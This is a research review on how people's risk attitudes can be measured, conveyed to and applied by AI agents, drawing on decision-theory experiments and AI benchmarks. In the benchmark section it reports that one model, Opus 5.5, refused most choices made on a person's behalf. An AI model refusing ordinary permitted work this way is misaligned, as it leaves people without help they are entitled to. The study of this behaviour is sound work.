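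Savage treated one violation of his own axioms as a mistake and stood by another. When he first saw Allais's lotteries, he chose as Allais predicted. He then compared the prizes ticket by ticket, saw that his choices conflicted with his axioms, and reversed one of the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote his remark that he had "corrected an error". But he kept his choices about Ellsberg's urn.

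Itzhak Gilboa has suggested using this kind of reflection as a test. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that a choice fails the test if the person wants to change it after learning about the axiom it violates. If the person would rather keep the choice, it is rational by their own standards.

### The same pattern without any risk

On average, people overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They also pay too much to avoid a small chance of losing money and too little to avoid a large one. Economists usually attribute this pattern to the risk function, r.

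Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern depends on risk. In the main experiment, 184 online participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, participants would get the contents of one random box, a 90 percent chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, they would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain. Any other value for the mirror is a mistake, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

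Participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued the mirror with $25 in ten boxes and undervalued the one with $25 in 90. Overall, the pattern was about 97 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also valued the lotteries further from their expected value (correlation 0.68). Only 14 percent of participants showed the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concludes that we can learn little about people's taste for risk from the pattern, and that policymakers shouldn't accommodate it when they judge what is good for people.

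If that is right, an AI could easily preserve a mistake. Suppose a principal values money linearly but prices a 90 percent chance of $25 at $18, only because they find the boxes hard to add up. The AI records r(0.9) as 18/25, or 0.72. If it then keeps r fixed, it will turn down good gambles because of a caution the principal doesn't have.

Oprea also asked for valuations in two ways. Changing the method affected people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. A settled attitude to risk seems unlikely to depend so heavily on how the question is asked.

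### Did the participants understand the task?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data and blamed the result on confusion. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75 percent of the participants in Oprea's experiments got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant priced the mirrors at their expected value but the lotteries in the usual pattern. About 21 percent of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

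Careless answers alone can produce the pattern. A 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, which is near the bottom of the scale, so most random answers will be too high. A 90 percent chance is worth $22.50, so most random answers will be too low. Wu avoided this problem in a new experiment by asking people to choose between two options instead of naming a value. They were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but the likelihood made no difference with mirrors.

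Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the medians are misleading. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average values of the mirrors differed from expected value in the usual direction, and errors with mirrors still predicted how participants valued lotteries. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through the questions.

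Both sets of results can be true, because many people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, while others made errors large and one-sided enough to shift the average. So the prices a principal gives for lotteries probably reflect some real attitude to risk if the principal is careful, but may reflect none if the principal is confused.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the pattern without risk, but denies that this is evidence against prospect theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, and wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker and Oprea disagree about whether to call the pattern a risk preference, but agree that it isn't a good guide to what would benefit someone.

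Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, checked people's understanding more directly. Their 999 participants made choices such as these:

- $23 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of $30
- a 20 percent chance of $23, or a 16 percent chance of $30

The second pair divides the chances in the first by five, so an expected utility maximizer who takes the $23 in one pair must take it in the other. But people chose the safer option 74 percent of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often when it wasn't. Allais's lotteries produce a similar shift.

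Many participants also had to write down the chances and prizes before choosing. They took the certain payment 75 percent of the time when they got these right and 67 percent when they made an error, so misunderstanding the odds doesn't explain their caution. Bernheim and colleagues also gave people riskless versions of the choices. When people understood that these involved no risk, both patterns were much weaker than with real risk.

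This is stronger evidence than the reanalysis of Oprea's data, because the researchers could check whether a participant understood each task. It still doesn't show that people endorse their caution, because participants who described a riskless task correctly often chose the smaller payment anyway. Understanding a task therefore doesn't rule out making a mistake in it.

### People who doubt their own valuations

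Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured how unsure people were about which decision was best for them. The less sure people were, the less they responded to differences in probability, and the closer their answers were to the middle of the range. The same happened when the researchers made a problem more complex. This uncertainty also predicted errors in how people formed beliefs and forecast economic variables, where attitudes to risk shouldn't matter.

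In a column about this research, Enke and Graeber suggest that people who don't quite understand a situation treat the odds as 50:50. In 2011, intelligence officers gave Barack Obama probabilities from 30 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Obama replied that it was a coin flip, which Enke and Graeber take as admitting ignorance.

Suppose a principal moves every probability three-tenths of the way toward 50 percent, so they treat a 10 percent chance as 22 percent and a 90 percent chance as 78 percent. An AI that measures these weights will record a risk function with the usual shape, although the principal has no view about risk and just doesn't trust their own grasp of the numbers. If the AI does trust the numbers, it has no obvious reason to copy the distortion.

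Doubt is hard to interpret, though. When Bernheim and colleagues asked participants why they weren't fully confident in a choice, many said they worried the gamble would turn out badly. Others found the two options almost equally good. Neither answer means the person thinks they made a mistake. In these experiments, less confident people also responded more strongly to changes in risky options, which is the opposite of what Enke and Graeber found. So an AI can't treat a principal's hesitation as permission to overrule them.

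Complexity may also explain part of people's response to ambiguity. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) asked people to choose among simple lotteries, complex lotteries with known odds, and one much like Ellsberg's urn. They conclude that a dislike of complexity plays an important role, separate from the dislike of ambiguity. If a principal avoids an option only because the odds are tedious to work out, an AI can remove that reason by working them out, but it can't do so if the principal objects that the odds are unknown.

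That objection has philosophical support. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* argues that a theory of rational belief should distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones. On this view, someone who refuses to settle on a single probability for black hasn't made an error, because any number they chose would be arbitrary.

### What people do when they reconsider

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people arguments about Savage's sure-thing principle and let them reconsider their choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. People tended to keep the choices that violated the principle. The study had only 29 participants and their choices were hypothetical, but Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse have since found similar results with modern methods. When Humphrey and Kruse challenged people with arguments about their earlier choices, many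 still thought those choices were reasonable.

Nielsen and Rehbeck found people more willing to change. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six axioms to make a choice on their behalf. About 85 percent accepted each axiom. The participants then chose between lotteries for themselves, and often violated the axioms they had accepted. When shown a conflict, participants could change their lottery choices, drop the axiom or leave everything as it was.

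| Axiom | Number of conflicts | Changed lottery choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Branch independence is the form of the independence axiom that Allais's choices violate. When people resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and either axiom, they mostly changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

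The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret, because they may not all be endorsements. People also left 49 percent of their violations of stochastic dominance unresolved, and hardly anyone would defend choosing an option with worse chances of every prize. Some of these people probably didn't see the conflict or had lost interest.

Some people apparently revise their choices because a rule is in front of them, not because they are convinced by it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered absurd rules, such as one requiring people to prefer C to A if they preferred A to B and B to C. Few people accepted these rules, but when those who did later violated them, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 20 percent of the conflicts.

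Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed this experiment and replicated it with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people regard violations of only two of the six as mistakes. These two are transitivity and the axiom that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice among the rest. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people see violations of independence or branch independence, the two axioms that matter most for risk attitudes, as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

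Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment in ways that made it easier to reject an axiom. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the standard axioms look better by comparison, and let people revisit all their relevant choices, including those that didn't conflict with an axiom they had accepted. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it. About 70 percent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, and the rest were mistakes. They could classify only about half of the participants. Of these, 52 percent intentionally violated at least one axiom, 24 percent made only mistakes, and 24 percent never violated any.

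Some of these intentional violations don't support a risk function. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that might cause regret. In one, if a certain number came up, the option with better overall chances would pay nothing while the other would pay €30. A person might avoid the first option because they would hate to learn they had missed the €30. A risk function can't represent this reason because it depends only on each option's own chances and prizes. A principal can therefore stand by a choice without endorsing the attitude an AI infers from it.

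Across the experiments, some people wanted to correct the choices that Allais predicted, and others wanted to keep them after hearing the argument against them. So an AI can't decide whether a particular principal's attitude is a mistake based on what most people do.

### Correcting for the risk function

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed that advisers should correct for probability weighting. They assumed that people's choices involve a risk function but that good advice should follow expected utility theory. The adviser allows for the weighting when measuring a person's utilities, then leaves it out and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Wakker describes the aim as recovering people's "true tastes" from choices that are partly irrational.

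The cautious knee patient, whose risk function is r(p) = p², shows how this can lead to advice that the client would reject. In a standard gamble, they say they would be indifferent about the operation at an 84 percent chance of success. An adviser who ignores the risk function will put the utility of the present knee at 0.84, while one who allows for it will get the correct value of 0.84², or about 0.7. An AI then reports that the actual chance of success is 80 percent.

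| Basis for the decision | Utility of the present knee | Value of the operation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's own attitude | 0.7 | 0.8² = 0.64 | Decline |
| Expected utility with the uncorrected answer | 0.84 | 0.8 | Decline |
| Expected utility with the corrected answer | 0.7 | 0.8 | Operate |

The uncorrected calculation leads to the same advice as following the patient's own attitude would, because it counts their caution as satisfaction with their present knee. The corrected calculation measures their satisfaction accurately but leaves out their caution.

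The correction can also make advice more cautious. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance a weight of 12 percent, and who values money linearly, would turn down a sure £8 for a 5 percent chance of £100. The corrected value of that chance is £5, so the adviser would tell them to take the £8.

Glenn Harrison and Don Ross have objected that this is paternalism, because the adviser overrides clients' preferences in favor of a theory the clients may not accept. Defenders can reply that advisers already correct their clients' arithmetic. If a client thinks a 2 percent annual fee will cost them 20 percent of their savings over 30 years, an adviser who points out that it will cost about 45 percent isn't imposing anything.

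The comparison works if the client accepts the correction once they understand it, as people who miscalculate a fee usually do. But the knee patient may understand the calculation and still say that a one in five chance of a worse knee is too much to risk. If Buchak is right that people can rationally differ in their risk functions, the adviser is replacing the patient's attitude with a different one, not correcting a mistake.

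The correction is easier to defend when the adviser can't ask the client, or when the risk function came from prices the client gave in a hurry. Even then, the correction removes the whole risk function, although only part of it may be a mistake.

### Keeping the pessimism and removing the insensitivity

Insensitivity, the weak response to differences in probability, is plausibly a cognitive limit. It resembles the errors people make with mirrors, and it appears when people are unsure of their own valuations. Pessimism looks more like a stance, because a person can give a reason for it, such as wanting to protect what they already have.

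The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula that has a separate number for each:

r(p) = exp(−β · (−ln p)^α)

The number α measures sensitivity. When it is below 1, the curve is flatter in the middle, so the person distinguishes less between moderate chances. The number β measures pessimism, and raising it lowers the whole curve. If α is 1, the formula becomes p to the power of β, so the knee patient's p² reflects pessimism (β = 2) and no insensitivity.

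Suppose instead that a principal has α = 0.6 and β = 1.3, and values money linearly. An AI that considers only insensitivity a mistake can set α to 1 and keep β. The table compares the value of a chance of £100 when the AI makes this partial correction, keeps the whole risk function, or removes it.

| Chance of £100 | Whole risk function kept | Insensitivity removed | Whole risk function removed |
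| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | £11.70 | £5.00 | £10.00 |
| 80 percent | £58.90 | £74.80 | £80.00 |

Both the principal and an expected utility maximizer would take the 10 percent chance over a sure £8. But the partial correction recommends the sure £8, because it removes the insensitivity that had been offsetting the principal's pessimism. With the 80 percent chance, the principal would take a sure £70, but the partial correction recommends the gamble.

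How much pessimism remains depends on the formula. Baillon and colleagues' experiment on learning used one with *a* for insensitivity and *b* for pessimism, which fits the same two prices if *a* is about 0.33 and *b* about 0.23. Setting *a* to 0 while keeping *b* makes the 80 percent chance worth about £69, so the AI would now recommend the sure £70. But it also gives the 10 percent chance a negative weight, which makes no sense. That formula doesn't allow anyone to be pessimistic without also being insensitive. The mixed answer is appealing, but an AI needs more evidence than a few prices to decide what to keep.

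### Finding out for one person

If a principal prices an 80 percent chance of £100 at £59, an AI could start by asking what they would pay for a riskless payment of 80 percent of £100, presented in the same format. It first has to check that they know there is no risk, since many of Oprea's participants may not have realized this. If they answer £80, difficulty with the calculation probably doesn't explain the low price of the gamble. If they answer £59, the AI can show them why the riskless payment is worth £80 and then ask about the gamble again. A higher price the second time would suggest that the first price was partly a mistake.

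Prices at several probabilities help distinguish insensitivity from pessimism. A principal who is only insensitive will pay too much for a 10 percent chance and too little for an 80 percent chance, while one who is only pessimistic will pay too little for both. If the insensitivity is a cognitive limit, it should shrink when the AI explains the odds more clearly or gives the principal more practice. But if it doesn't shrink, that wouldn't prove that the principal endorses it. Oprea found much the same pattern when he used four boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier.

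To find out whether the principal endorses their pessimism, the AI has to let them reconsider it. It could show them one of their own choices next to the choice that expected utility theory recommends, with the best argument for each. It should present both sides because some people will change their choices to fit whatever rule they see, as some did with Nielsen and Rehbeck's absurd rules. The AI should also make it as easy to reject the axiom as to change the choice, and ask again later in case the principal was tired or eager to please. If the knee patient can explain why expected utility theory recommends the operation, and still declines it a week later, the AI has little reason to treat the refusal as an error.

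## Can a person's attitude be conveyed to an AI, and what does the AI do without it?

A person can convey enough about their attitude to help an AI predict their choices, but current methods don't reliably separate the attitude from the person's utilities. Two ways of measuring the same person's attitude often give different results, and the person's behavior fits several explanations. An AI that doesn't know the attitude still has to choose, and most of the newer models researchers have tested usually pick the option with the highest average payoff, although most people are more cautious.

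### Showing an AI choices or giving it instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences about risk better by choosing or by describing. They analyzed data from 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 the person's 13 choices and another copy the instructions. Each copy then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants could win money through the AIs' choices as well as their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

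| What the prediction used | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 of the person's choices | 74% |
| An expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The first five rows are Claude's predictions. Claude predicted slightly better from past choices than from written instructions, and the difference is statistically clear. Out of 13 new choices, it got about 8.5 right with no information, 9.2 with the instructions and 9.6 with the past choices. With only two past choices, it did as well as with the instructions if those two came from the harder pairs or from pairs like Allais's.

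People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the ones Claude wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546 and used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but its instructions worked no better than the participants' own.

The difference in accuracy between predictions from instructions and predictions from past choices was largest for people whose choices often conflicted with expected utility theory. Their attitudes matter most to the belief-value split. In some of the pairs, participants could choose as Allais predicted or show the opposite pattern, and both conflict with the theory. Three-quarters of the participants did one or the other at least once. Each additional conflict lowered the accuracy of predictions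 from instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and from past choices by 2.6 points. Among people with no conflicts, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Ellis and Huang suggest that an expected utility maximizer only has to describe a utility function, while other people also have to explain how they weight probabilities.

Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. The AI given their past choices was more accurate for 46 percent of them, the AI given their instructions was more accurate for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Among participants without a tie, 56 percent picked the more accurate AI when they had to choose one to act for them, which is not distinguishable from chance. An AI therefore can't rely on a principal's confidence that their instructions accurately express what they want.

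The two kinds of information given to the AI often conflict. When they pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two models given the same information about a principal could therefore give that principal different advice.

### Predicting choices without finding the risk function

None of this shows that the AI found anyone's risk function. The expected utility model in the last row of the table has no risk function, and it predicted people's choices as well as the AI did. Prospect theory, which has one, gave similar results. So an AI could be right 74 percent of the time whether or not it had detected that a person weights probabilities.

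The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, but under the belief-value split, an AI must work out what a person would prefer when its evidence changes the odds. An AI that mistook the risk function p² for a square-root utility could predict every choice between bets that pay one prize or nothing, but still give bad advice about a bet with a guaranteed minimum.

The experiment also counted an AI as correct when it predicted a choice that the person would regret on reflection. Every lottery had known odds, so the experiment didn't test whether people can convey ambiguity attitudes to an AI.

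### Why different questions give different answers

An AI could instead measure the attitude directly with existing methods from economics and psychology. The third paper in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), reviews these methods and finds most of them unreliable.

One common method is the price list. In a version by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, each of ten lines offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize in both lotteries rises from 10 percent on the first line to 100 percent on the last. Someone who wants the highest average payoff switches to the riskier lottery on the fifth line. The principal with linear utility and r(p) = p² and an expected utility maximizer with a square-root utility both switch on the seventh, so the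 AI can't determine which of them it is serving from even perfectly careful answers to this list.

In another method, people choose between lotteries in separate pairs. The pairs are easier to understand than a list, but the AI needs a statistical model to infer people's attitudes from their choices. In a third method, people rate their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10.

These methods can classify the same person differently. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a review by Holt and Laury, which found that different methods even rank people's caution differently. People also appear more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them, and behave differently when choosing between two lotteries than when pricing each one. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) used four common methods on the same people and got considerably different estimates.

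Holt and Laury found that people took fewer risks when they would actually receive the payoffs, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. An AI that learns a person's risk attitude from a few hypothetical questions will probably underestimate their caution, especially about large sums.

The most comprehensive evidence comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), who combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, whereas *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues divided the measures into people's statements about their willingness to take risks, their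 reports of how often they do risky things such as smoking, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Correlations between these categories were about 0.1 or lower.

Asking more questions of the same kind probably wouldn't make the categories agree. The reliability of the measures explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well they agreed. Agreement depended more on whether two measures concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment. This fits Stefánsson and Bradley's example of the gambler who is careful only with his health.

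The measures that would be most useful for the split are also the least reliable. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate that 61 percent of the variation in people's stated willingness to take risks reflects something other than random error, compared with 25 percent of the variation in task results. Neth's method for finding r consists of such tasks. If a principal rates their willingness to take risks as 3 out of 10, that answer is fairly dependable, but the AI can't work out r(0.7) from it.

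Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that an AI start by asking the 0-to-10 question, which gives a dependable answer, and use it to place the person in one of five broad classes. The AI might plan for someone in the most cautious class to reach the airport six hours before an international flight, and for someone in the boldest class to arrive one hour before. It could then adjust separately for each area of life, based on the person's behavior there. A survey of 22,000 Germans gives this starting point some support, because a single factor explained about 60 percent of the variation in people's stated attitudes across areas such as health, driving and finance.

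Sorting people into broad classes can cause errors when a decision is close. Suppose the AI uses *p* to the power of 1.5 for everyone in a class, but this principal's risk function is *p*². The AI values a 0.7 chance of 100 at about 59, while the principal values it at 49, so the AI would wrongly turn down a sure 55. A precise measurement of the principal's attitude would avoid this error only if it were accurate, and one based on a handful of lottery questions might be further off than the class.

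### When an AI learns values from behavior

An AI can also learn from what people do, without asking them questions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behavior and infers a reward function, which plays the role of utilities. Most such programs assume that people maximize expected reward, perhaps with some random errors. If a person overweights or underweights some probabilities, the program can account for this only by changing the rewards.

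For example, suppose a robot's user thinks a collision is as bad as a delay of 100 seconds, but gives a 1 percent chance of a collision a weight of about 12 percent. The user will accept a detour of nearly 12 seconds to avoid it. A robot that assumes the user maximizes expected utility will conclude from this that a collision is as bad as a delay of about 1,170 seconds. If better sensors then show that the chance is 10 percent, someone with this kind of risk function would accept a detour of about 22 seconds, but the robot would accept one of 117. Even with the correct probability, the robot gets the user's values wrong because it recorded their attitude to risk as part of how much they dislike collisions.

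The risk function in this example comes from *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave it to simulated users of a robot moving among pedestrians. The users compared the robot's possible actions, each with many possible outcomes, and two programs estimated what the users cared about. The program that allowed for prospect theory chose better actions for users who followed that theory, while the simpler program, which assumed expected utility, did better for users who maximized expected utility.

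These users followed exactly the theory that one of the programs assumed, and real people may not. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* therefore shows how an attitude can distort the inferred values, but not how well a program would recover a real person's attitude.

Researchers have been trying to learn people's attitudes along with their values for about a decade. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) describes a program that infers both from how people drive. It matched their behavior better than a program that assumed they were risk-neutral. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) demonstrates another way to estimate a risk attitude, using a simple grid and a model of ride-sharing passengers. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019)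 made learning more efficient by choosing situations likely to reveal something new about the person. They represent the attitude as a set of distorted probability distributions, which mixes belief with attitude much as the set of priors in maxmin expected utility does.

More data about a person's choices helps only if the program's possible explanations include the right one. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) represents the risk attitude as a utility function and finds that behavior in a single environment only partly determines it. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a program that picks from a list of candidate attitudes. When simulated people followed their own attitude in only 60 percent of their choices, the program needed about 100 rounds to begin to identify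 it. When the true attitude wasn't on the list, the program could settle on a similar but incorrect one with near certainty.

### Why perfect prediction wouldn't be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, someone who always buys insurance may want security and act sensibly to get it, may want exposure to risk but always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and buy insurance by reflex.

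Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the rewards and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, and the reflex may be simpler than either. The proof assumes that the AI can predict everything the person will do, so raising the 74 percent in Ellis and Huang's experiment to 100 wouldn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it can't get from observation alone.

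Buchak's theorem gives a unique risk function, but only because it starts from a person's preferences and assumes those preferences satisfy her axioms. An AI that starts from behavior has to decide whether the risk function is part of the person's values or a bias in their planner. The knee patient declines the operation in both cases, so the AI has to ask them or make an assumption.

Even if the AI knows how a person plans, it can't fully determine their rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a whole family of reward functions leads to the same behavior, however much of it the AI sees. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is gray may want to stay dry, or may just like carrying an umbrella under gray skies. Both explanations fit as long as gray skies mean rain. If an AI learns that today's clouds won't bring any, it should advise leaving the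 umbrella at home under the first explanation and taking it under the second. The ambiguity is harmless when the AI only imitates the person, but it can change the advice when the AI replaces the person's probabilities with its own.

### What AI models do by default

An AI often has to act before it has learned anything about its principal. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how models choose in this situation. In the simplest test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers varied the sure number to find the model's certainty equivalent.

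In the main line of GPT models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as neutral, although the gamble pays 10 on average. The sure amounts rose one token at a time, so a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

Newer models from several other companies have also moved toward maximizing expected value. Most of the older models could already calculate expected value correctly, but details of the scenario more often led them to choose another option. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35 percent with GPT-4o to 93 percent with GPT-5.6.

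Maximizing expected value is narrower than maximizing expected utility, because it treats every extra token or dollar as equally valuable. An AI that maximizes expected value for a principal in effect assumes a linear utility function and the risk function r(p) = p. The principal with r(p) = p² values the 20-token gamble at 5, so an AI that turned down a sure 9 tokens for it would give up almost twice what the gamble is worth to them. Across the conditions of Holt and Laury's experiments, only 13 to 29 percent of participants were neutral about risk, and 56 to 81 percent were averse to it.

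Mikaelson and colleagues also asked models to choose on behalf of a human by estimating what that person would prefer. The models had no information about the person. The table shows the certainty equivalents of six of the nine models.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
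| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, and the other four made no clear distinction. The extra caution may reflect a guess about how people typically feel about risk. That guess would suit many people better than neutrality, but it would be wrong for a bold person.

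A model that looks risk-neutral in one test may not be risk-neutral in another. When the prizes were in dollars and the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to a certainty equivalent about 8 percent below the average payoff. Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent went from 10 percent below the average to 24 percent below. An AI that someone tries out with a small investment may therefore be more cautious with their savings.

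Claude Opus 5 was the main exception to the trend toward neutrality, with strong risk aversion in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it chose a safer fund for teachers' pensions over a riskier one, though it noted that the riskier fund had the higher average return. One reason it gave was that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. An expected utility maximizer could give the same reason, because it is about how much the outcomes are worth. The stated reason may also not be what produced the choice.

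Opus 5 was also more sensitive to how the researchers asked. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it was shown the sure amounts together or one at a time, while the other three models in this comparison showed no change. The scores measure variation, so Opus 5's higher scores mean it was less stable, although the text of *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* calls it the more stable model. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused to make 69 percent of the token choices on behalf of a person when the tokens had no stated use.

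All of these gambles had even odds, so they provide little evidence about the rest of a risk function. For instance, Prelec's formula with α = 0.6 and β = 0.86 gives an even chance a weight of almost exactly one half, but a 5 percent chance a weight of 19 percent and a 90 percent chance a weight of 80 percent. A model with this risk function and linear utility would look neutral in the benchmark, but would overpay for long shots and turn down good bets that would probably succeed.

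Mikaelson and colleagues also didn't try to separate the models' attitudes to risk from their utilities. Opus 5's certainty equivalent of about 8 tokens for a person fits a linear utility with r(0.5) = 0.4. It fits equally well with no risk weighting and a utility of *x* to the power of 0.76 for *x* tokens. A developer who wanted to replace the model's default attitude with a principal's own would first have to find out whether to change the risk weighting or the utility.

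## Who should decide the attitude: the person, the developer or the AI?

The person has the best claim when the AI knows their attitude and the choice mainly affects them. The developer has to choose a default for people whose attitude the AI doesn't know, and has good reason to set limits when other people share the risk. The case for letting an AI apply its own attitude is weak. A developer may still want an AI to be cautious about its own money and power for safety reasons, but that attitude doesn't have to affect the person's decisions.

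### Three views about choosing for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment will shorten their life by two years. Another has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient chooses the second treatment. A patient whose risk function is r(p) = p² considers it as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain, so they choose the first.

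Now suppose somebody else has to choose, and agrees with the patient about the odds and the value of each year. Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk they should use:

- Deferential: they should use the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it.
- Required: they should use one particular attitude, whatever they or the patient would prefer.
- Permissive: they may use any rational attitude, including their own.

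Buchak takes it as obvious that we should defer to someone's attitude if we know it, but the philosopher Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves.

There are two main arguments for deferring to the person's attitude. One is that this attitude helps determine what is in the person's interest, so the sure loss is better for the cautious patient and the gamble for the neutral one. The other is that respecting people's autonomy means choosing as they would choose. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about AI in medical treatment, concludes that deference is the only appropriate response when patients' attitudes are known.

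A required attitude makes more sense when one decision affects many people. Suppose two patients both have the risk function p². One policy gives each of them 30. Another gives 100 to one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and nothing to the other. Each patient values a half chance of 100 at 25, so both prefer the first policy, although it produces a total of 60 and the second always produces 100. Thoma cites several theorems about conflicts of this kind. Some of these conflicts disappear if the decision-maker uses a single neutral attitude for everyone, but a decision-maker who cares about equality may be happy to give up the extra 40. Health economists often apply a required attitude in practice by averaging the years of healthy life that a policy might produce, which treats every patient as risk neutral.

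Bovens supports the permissive view by appealing to the chooser's sense of responsibility. A doctor may be unwilling to let a terrible outcome happen "on my watch". Thoma points out that a doctor could give the same reason for being bolder than the patient, since they might be unwilling to deny someone their only chance of a decent life. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that doctors don't have to order every test an anxious patient wants, and that a financial adviser may refuse to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency.

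These arguments give little support to using an AI's own attitude. They depend on the chooser being accountable for the result, and for now an AI's users and developers are accountable for its choices. So if the permissive view allows anyone other than the principal to influence the attitude, it is probably the developer.

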